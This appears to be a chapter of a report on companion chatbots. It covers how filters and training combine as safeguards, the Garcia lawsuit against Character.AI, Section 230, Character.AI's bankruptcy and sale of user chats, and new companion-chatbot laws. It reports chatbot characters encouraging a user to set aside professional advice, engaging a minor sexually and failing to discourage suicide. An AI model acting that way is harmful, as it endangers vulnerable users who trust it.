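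Retraining could have caused the same grief as filters. In another experiment, with 302 companion users, De Freitas and colleagues described an update that only made the companion better at understanding emotions and staying on topic. The average mourning score was 21, compared with 14 for no change. Replika's users were probably reacting to a sudden and unexplained change in someone they thought they knew, whatever software caused it. The method still affects how easily a company can undo a mistake. It can switch a filter off for selected accounts, but it can undo retraining only if it kept the old model. Luka reversed much of its decision for existing users in seven weeks.

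### The arithmetic of layers

Operators can combine safeguards so that a filter catches some of the unsafe replies that the model still writes. If u is the share of the model's replies that are unsafe, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and n is the number of replies in a conversation, then the chance that at least one unsafe reply reaches the user is

P = 1 − (1 − u × (1 − c))ⁿ

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 2% of replies in a risky conversation are unsafe. Without a filter, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A filter that catches 90% of unsafe replies reduces their share to 0.2%, which lowers the chance to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%.

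But a filter's test results may not apply to the replies that this model gets wrong. Suppose the operator tests the filter on 100 unsafe replies, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. The filter catches all the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, or 90% overall. If the operator has already trained its model to avoid obviously unsafe replies, though, only subtle ones are left, and the filter catches half of those. Then 1% of all replies are unsafe and get through, and the chance of at least one in 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Two safeguards that miss the same cases protect users much less than you would expect from their separate scores, and this overlap could easily arise if an operator trained both on the same labelled examples.

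The formula also assumes that the replies are independent, meaning that an unsafe reply doesn't change the chance that the next one will be unsafe. This assumption is less plausible in long conversations because the model's input includes its earlier replies. For example, a reply that praises a user for stopping her medication can make similar replies more likely.

If unsafe replies cluster in this way, fewer conversations contain them, but each affected conversation contains more. In 1,000 conversations of 50 replies each, a 2% rate gives 1,000 unsafe replies. These would affect about 640 conversations if they occurred independently, but only 100 if each affected conversation had ten. Even if the filter still had an independent 90% chance of catching each unsafe reply, a conversation with ten would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one getting through. If the filter misclassified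 the whole conversation as fiction, it might miss all ten.

Short tests can also underestimate u. Suppose the rate is 2% for the first ten replies and 4% for the next 40. A tester who stopped after ten replies would predict a 64% chance of trouble over all 50 replies, but the actual chance would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.96⁴⁰, or 84%.

### Could a good model make monitoring unnecessary?

Preventing harm through training is more attractive than monitoring because users who get a sensible reply lose nothing, whereas blocking a reply interrupts them and reviewing one reduces their privacy. If the model almost never wrote anything dangerous, most of the monitoring would only inconvenience innocent people.

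It is hard to verify that the model is that good. Suppose an operator claims that fewer than one reply in 100,000 is unsafe. To support the claim with 95% confidence, it would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen replies and find no unsafe ones, since 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At a minute each, reading them would take 5,000 hours for a single version of the model. Software can do most of the checking, but that would also be a form of monitoring. Even if the claim is true, a service that sends 12 million replies a day could send up to 120 unsafe ones daily.

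A good model also doesn't alert the company when a user keeps requesting child abuse material. If OpenAI's account is right, it learned of the problem in AI Dungeon through monitoring.

Still, this doesn't justify having staff routinely read private chats, because an operator can test the model on invented conversations, scan for a few very serious categories, and invite users to submit bad replies. AI Dungeon now comes fairly close to this approach. The better the model is, the easier it is to justify limiting human review to reports and emergencies.

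### Could monitoring make up for a permissive model?

Filtering a model's replies appeals to companies that want lively, uninhibited companions, or that use someone else's model and can't retrain it. In principle, a perfect filter could make any model safe, but an imperfect one can't when a large share of the model's replies are unsafe.

Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts in a risky conversation are unsafe. A filter catches 90% of those and, to make the assumption generous, never blocks a safe draft. Of every 100 drafts, it passes 80 safe ones and 2 unsafe ones, so 2.4% of the replies users read are unsafe. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 71%, slightly higher than for the earlier model with no filter. To reduce that chance to 10%, the filter would have to catch more than 99% of unsafe drafts. Character platforms gave unsafe answers to 65% of the deliberately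 difficult questions that Wei and colleagues asked, so 20% is not an unreasonable figure for a risky conversation.

The filter would also block 18% of drafts. Drafting several replies, as AI Dungeon does, would hide most of the interruptions. If three drafts were independent, all of them would fail only 0.6% of the time. But the drafts all continue the same story, so when one fails, the others probably will too. The operator also has to pay for each draft.

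Monitoring compensates better when the forbidden content is narrow and easy to recognise. A filter for a few extreme subjects is more likely to work than one for everything "objectionable", and it interrupts fewer people. Monitoring is also the quickest way to respond to a newly discovered fault, since an operator can add a rule today and retrain the model later. Latitude had to act quickly in 2021, and a temporary filter was a reasonable choice, but the company was wrong to punish players based on a barely tested filter before checking what the model had learned.

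Besides monitoring, an operator that can't retrain its model can rewrite the system prompt, remove characters that invite unsafe replies, or choose a different model. If a filter has to block one draft in six, changing the model is probably the better use of the money.

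## What courts and regulators require when the rules fail

A companion company can rely on its ban on harmful content when it closes an account or deletes a character, but the ban is much less useful when somebody sues over a reply the company's own model wrote.

### What a ban is worth in court

The terms of service are a contract with the user. If a child dies, the parents can sue for their own loss and a state attorney general can sue to protect the public, even though they never accepted the terms. Minors can also cancel most contracts under American state law, so an operator trying to enforce its terms against a 14-year-old starts with a weak case.

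A company's ban on harmful content can even help the plaintiff. A company that forbids the encouragement of suicide has shown that it foresaw the danger, and foreseeability is a large part of proving negligence. If the company also tells parents that its rules keep children safe but rarely enforces them, it may have misled the parents. Warnings are more useful to the defence. Character.AI could cite the line under its text box telling users that everything is fiction, though a court would still have to decide whether that warning was enough for a teenager.

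People who sue companion chatbot companies mostly argue that the product was defective or that the company deceived consumers about its safety. Since late 2025, they have also been able to use statutes written specifically for such chatbots.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the best-known product case in October 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, aged 14, when the app was rated suitable for children of 12. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist.

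Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone and had quit his school basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A human therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, sent the character his last messages and died by suicide.

Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protected the characters' replies and that Character.AI was not a product.

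Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the defendants' arguments in May 2025. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court had allowed a beer vendor to defend the rights of her young male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's replies were speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. The defendants had compared the chatbot's characters to figures in video games and people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why the comparison held for "words strung together by an LLM".

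Free-speech advocates disliked this part of the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory" and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, also criticises the judge's doubts. Another AEI article describes the precedents behind the company's defence, in which courts dismissed claims that blamed films, music or games for a young person's suicide.

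The critics are probably right that some chatbot output deserves protection. If a user asks a character for a satirical poem about a president, the poem is political expression, and a state ban on such poems would raise an obvious First Amendment problem even though no human wrote them. But not every legal claim about the app is about speech. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argued that the design was defective because it lacked age checks and a filter for obscene material, and that fixing these faults would not restrict protected speech.

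Conway allowed the product claims to continue so far as they concerned defects in the app, rather than ideas or expression within it. A missing age check is a defect in the app whatever the characters talk about. A missing filter is harder to classify, because a filter's only purpose is to change what users can read. A later court that treats chatbot replies as speech might therefore accept Garcia's claim about age checks and reject her claim about filters.

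She lost one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Futurism notes that this is hard to prove when the person who allegedly suffered the distress has died.

### Suppliers of the model

The ruling also matters to companies that supply models to companion services. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and the integration made the product defective.

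Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on a chatbot called LaMDA, which Google refused to release in 2021 on safety and fairness grounds. In 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's model and rehired both founders. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI, partly because Google's own researchers had warned that people read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

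Conway would not have accepted a claim based only on Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public. It therefore looks much harder to sue on this theory a volunteer who shares a fine-tuned model on a website, as the makers of Chub AI's models did, than a supplier that adapts a model and runs it for one customer. But a supplier that publishes a model that is itself defective could still face a claim, because the first test for component makers doesn't require the supplier to have helped with the product.

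*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in 2026, and *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the final dismissal of Garcia's case to October. No jury decided whether the app caused her son's death or whether the company's safeguards were reasonable. Conway's trial-court ruling decided only whether a claim could proceed, and other courts don't have to follow it.

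### Who provided the reply?

Garcia's case also left open whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies. Under the relevant part, subsection (c)(1), courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. This is why a social network rarely has to pay for a user's defamatory post. The protection doesn't apply if the service was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

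An operator could argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote. The user wrote the prompt, a creator wrote the character definition, and millions of other people wrote the training text. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other people's pages, and the operator could argue that a chatbot does something similar with shorter extracts.

In the antidepressant test, the model, not the tester, produced the therapist character's reply, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The company had chosen or trained that model, so it was at least partly responsible for creating those words. In a 2008 case against the flatmate-finding site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses its legal protection for other people's content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A model that adds encouragement to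 a conversation about suicide seems to make that kind of contribution.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover text that an AI generates. Courts don't have to follow what legislators say decades after passing a law, but the law's wording supports their reading. The operator has a stronger claim to protection when the model repeats a user's words, and the strongest claim for the character definition, which a user wrote. One conversation could therefore contain both protected and unprotected text.

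Character.AI did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's claims. Arguing that the chatbot's replies were other people's information would have been awkward while also seeking First Amendment protection, though relying on listeners' rights reduced the conflict. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, makes the related point that the defendants' role under the First Amendment is unclear if they don't claim to be the publishers.

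Even a broad reading of Section 230 might not have protected the company, because a claim about missing age checks looks similar to the one allowed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In that case, the same appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned the app's design and did not depend on any message.

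### Promising more safety than the service provides

To prove a deception claim, a regulator generally has to show that the company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter important to them. It doesn't have to show that anyone died or was injured. An age rating, a statement that the service is safe for teenagers, or a character's promise of confidentiality could be evidence.

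Kentucky took this route in January 2026 when it sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the two founders as well as the company. LegalReader reports that the state wants a court order against "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair" practices in how the company designs and promotes the service. According to Jones, the state also alleges that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. None of these allegations has gone to trial.

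The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked it to investigate characters that pose as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Earlier that year, three advocacy groups had complained to the FTC about Replika's marketing. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

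In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI. Among other things, it ordered them to explain how they monitor and enforce their own community guidelines and age limits. Their public terms do not explain this, but the companies are required to answer the FTC. The inquiry was a study and did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing.

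State attorneys general asked 13 companies, including Chai, Luka and Nomi, for safety testing, clear warnings and recall procedures in a joint letter, according to the State of Connecticut. An operator could carry out something like a product recall by withdrawing a faulty model and telling the people who had used it.

A side effect of deception law is that a company can reduce its risk by promising less. A company that publishes detailed safety rules gives regulators more statements to check than one that publishes a single vague sentence. Clauses saying that an operator "may, but is not obligated to" monitor its service also help limit what it has promised. Regulators can correct this incentive only by imposing duties that don't depend on a company's promises.

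### Character.AI closes chat to minors

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. It called this an extraordinary step and "more conservative than our peers", in a statement that Giella quotes. The company cited questions from regulators as a reason. Garcia's case had also survived the motion to dismiss, and in October senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes. At least one of these probably affected the decision too, but the company has not said how much weight it gave them.

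The company probably lost users because of the change, but its audience figures can't show how many. The latest figure has no clear date, and the company was also cutting costs and adding advertisements.

### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if nobody made a workable offer.

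*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in court documents that its enormous legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects financial figures from press reports of the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $2.5 million a month on salaries and benefits. Its total monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Even its best month's revenue would not have covered the average monthly computing bill for that period, let alone the costs of staff or lawyers.

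Safety obligations may still have contributed in ways that the figures don't show separately. Teenagers who left could no longer see advertisements or buy subscriptions, and investors may have avoided a company facing so many claims. These inferences are reasonable, but nobody has published the numbers to test them. The company also saved money by fine-tuning openly available models instead of building its own, so its last models depended more on other developers' safety work than its early ones had.

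Bankruptcy limits what courts can do. It automatically pauses most private lawsuits, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to share what is left with the other creditors. States can usually continue cases that protect public safety, but they can't simply collect a fine from the company's remaining money. The company also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer could run the same characters on the same models without paying for injuries caused under the old owner.

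### Who gets the chats

Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information can sell that information only in a way that respects the policy, or after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and considered whether the sale would break other laws. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman anyway, as did a coalition of states.

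On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. By 18 November he had ordered the appointment, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The states objected on privacy grounds and also argued that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

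The buyer's identity was also a problem. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, with an offer of $10 million plus some liabilities. The company wanted to keep its backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, Harrison Dupré reports.

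The final bid was more than three times as high, and The News International puts its cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate $20 million deal that includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has yet to approve either sale. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names Immersive Holdings LLC as the backup buyer for the platform if the first sale is not completed.

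Excluding under-18s' accounts from the sale addresses the complaint about their chats, but the company may already have trained its models on those chats. Jones argues that deleting a conversation doesn't prove that a model retains nothing from it, and wants the court to pause the sale until someone has checked how the company built its models. The states asked the court to exclude both sensitive data and any models trained on it.

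In 2022 an FTC settlement required WW International, the owner of Weight Watchers, to destroy models it had built with data from children under 13. An earlier order against the photo app Everalbum was similar. But destroying Character.AI's models could leave the buyer with an app that can't produce a reply, so the court may be reluctant to order it before anyone has proved that the company used the data unlawfully. The company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from. An independent check of those records would be a sensible first step.

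### What the laws require

Most of the new laws require companies to take certain actions, such as detecting suicidal messages or telling users that they are talking to software. They place few requirements on how companies word their lists of banned content. The table shows what each set of rules covers.

| Rules | Wording of the terms | Model and product design | Monitoring | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
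| California's SB 243 | No | Prevention of self-harm content, and sexual limits for known minors | In practice, to notice suicidal messages | AI notices, a published protocol and annual reports |
| New York's companion law | No | A way to respond to suicidal messages | Reasonable efforts to detect them | AI notices to all users |
| Australia's codes and standards | Yes, for some unlawful material | Limits on harmful output and children's access | Yes, depending on the service and its risks | Information for users and the regulator |
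| EU data protection law, used in Italy | The privacy policy, but not content bans | Protection of children's data | Age checks where the risk requires them | How the company uses personal data |
| EU digital services and AI laws | Yes, for platforms that host users' content | A ban on seriously harmful manipulation | No general duty to monitor hosted content | AI notices and reasons for moderation decisions |
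| China's draft of December 2025 | Mostly no | Bans on harmful content and emotional manipulation | Detection of distress and dependence | AI notices and reminders to take breaks |

#### California and New York

Under California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, an operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. These duties cover adults as well as children.

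If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it's time for a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The words "knows is a minor" limit these duties considerably, because a company that never checks ages may not know which users are minors.

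From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users are in danger, that the service detects danger well, or that its filter flags harmless fiction that mentions death. Operators must also describe their protocols and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, which may help to distinguish these possibilities.

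Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a user proved that a missing notice had injured her 20 times, and a court counted each time as a violation, she could claim $20,000 without showing that she had lost that much money. Operators therefore have more reason to comply than they would if only an overworked public official could enforce the law.

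New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to help. They must also tell every user that the companion isn't human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a long one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't require a service's terms to mention suicide.

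#### Australia

Australian rules regulate more of how the service works. Industry standards for unlawful material, in force since December 2024, cover terms of use as well as technical safeguards, so the gaps that eSafety found in the terms of Nomi and Chub AI were a matter of legal compliance. Further codes, in force since 9 March 2026, cover material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, including pornography and content promoting self-harm. Companion services with a high risk of producing such material must check users' ages or otherwise keep children away from it.

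A company that breaks the rules risks civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A court could impose far less, but the maximum would be enormous for a business the size of Nomi, which has seven employees. Chai had ended free chat in Australia by the day before the newer codes took effect. The timing suggests the law had some influence.

#### Italy and the rest of the EU

Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data, not the content of conversations, so stricter content rules would not have prevented the fine. The Garante found that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately informed them about that use, and had no age checks when the authority intervened in February 2023. The Garante also considered Luka's later age checks inadequate and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

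The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to explain their restrictions in clear language, including how they use software and human review. They must apply those restrictions diligently and proportionately, and must normally give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account. JanitorAI refuses to explain its decisions in detail, which would be hard to defend if a regulator found the reasons it does give too vague.

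The Act fits characters better than conversations, for much the same reason that Section 230 does. A character definition is information that a user provides and the platform stores, whereas the model's reply is not. The smallest companies are exempt from some of the duties, such as running an internal appeals system.

The EU's AI Act covers more of the conversation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might apply to a companion that discourages a depressed teenager from seeking help, but probably not to one that only flatters its users. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

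Lawsuits like Garcia's will also soon be easier in the European Union. Member states must apply a new product liability directive by 9 December 2026, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants will still have to show that the app was defective and caused the injury.

#### China

China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services grew out of a draft that its internet regulator published for comment in December 2025. The draft was much broader than the American laws. It banned companions from encouraging suicide or manipulating users emotionally, and also covered the political content that Chinese internet rules usually prohibit. It would have required providers to assess users' emotional state and dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

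The draft required a human to take over when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and to notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. The system would have had to check every conversation for such threats, but staff would have had to step in only after it found one. The draft also required separate consent before a provider could train models on users' interactions, which is stricter than the practice of the companies that answered eSafety.

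Chinese regulators often revise a draft before they adopt it, so these provisions show the original approach and not necessarily a provider's current duties.

### Objections to the new duties

An operator that fears a lawsuit may block every mention of suicide, including a bereaved user's memories and scenes like the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. California's law makes this more likely because its term "self-harm content" can describe a thoughtful story as well as an instruction. However, the law requires a protocol and doesn't make the operator liable for every sentence about self-harm. New York's duty to detect and refer is easier to combine with open conversation, since a service can display a helpline number and let the character continue. To avoid excessive blocking, legislators should probably regulate encouragement and instructions, but not discussion.

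Adults can also object that the state should not supervise their fiction. This is a good argument against extending the limits on sexual content from minors to everybody, which California and New York have not done. It is weaker against telling an adult that a therapist character is software or giving her a helpline number she can ignore. But age checks affect adults even when the rule they enforce applies only to children, because an adult has to prove her age to avoid the children's version.

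In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He was concerned that the stricter bill might amount to a complete ban. His reading was plausible, because no operator could honestly promise that an open-ended chatbot was incapable of harm. Supporters of the bill could reply that Character.AI decided within weeks to close open-ended chat to minors.

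The objection about surveillance is harder to answer because a company can't detect suicidal messages without inspecting messages, and Character.AI's risk scores show how a record created for safety can end up in a bankruptcy sale. California prohibits personal identifiers in the annual reports, but that rule covers only what operators send to the state. A better law would also limit how long an operator can keep a flag, who can read it, and whether a buyer of the company can acquire it. Under such a law, software could still show a helpline number immediately and then discard the result.

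Companies also complain about following different rules in each state. New York requires reminders for everyone, California requires regular ones for known minors, and the two states define a companion differently. An operator can meet both reminder requirements by reminding everyone every three hours, so those rules don't seriously conflict. Definitions and reporting duties are more expensive to reconcile, especially for a company with no lawyers, and the laws in Oregon and Washington add to the work.

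A single federal law would solve that problem, but it could also replace strong protections with weak ones. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government. Colorado's attorney general later joined a coalition against a federal bill called the KIDS Act while supporting stronger protections for children online (Colorado Attorney General, *Attorney General Phil Weiser joins coalition opposing KIDS Act*, 2026). A federal minimum that states could add to would preserve those protections, though companies would still face some differences between states.
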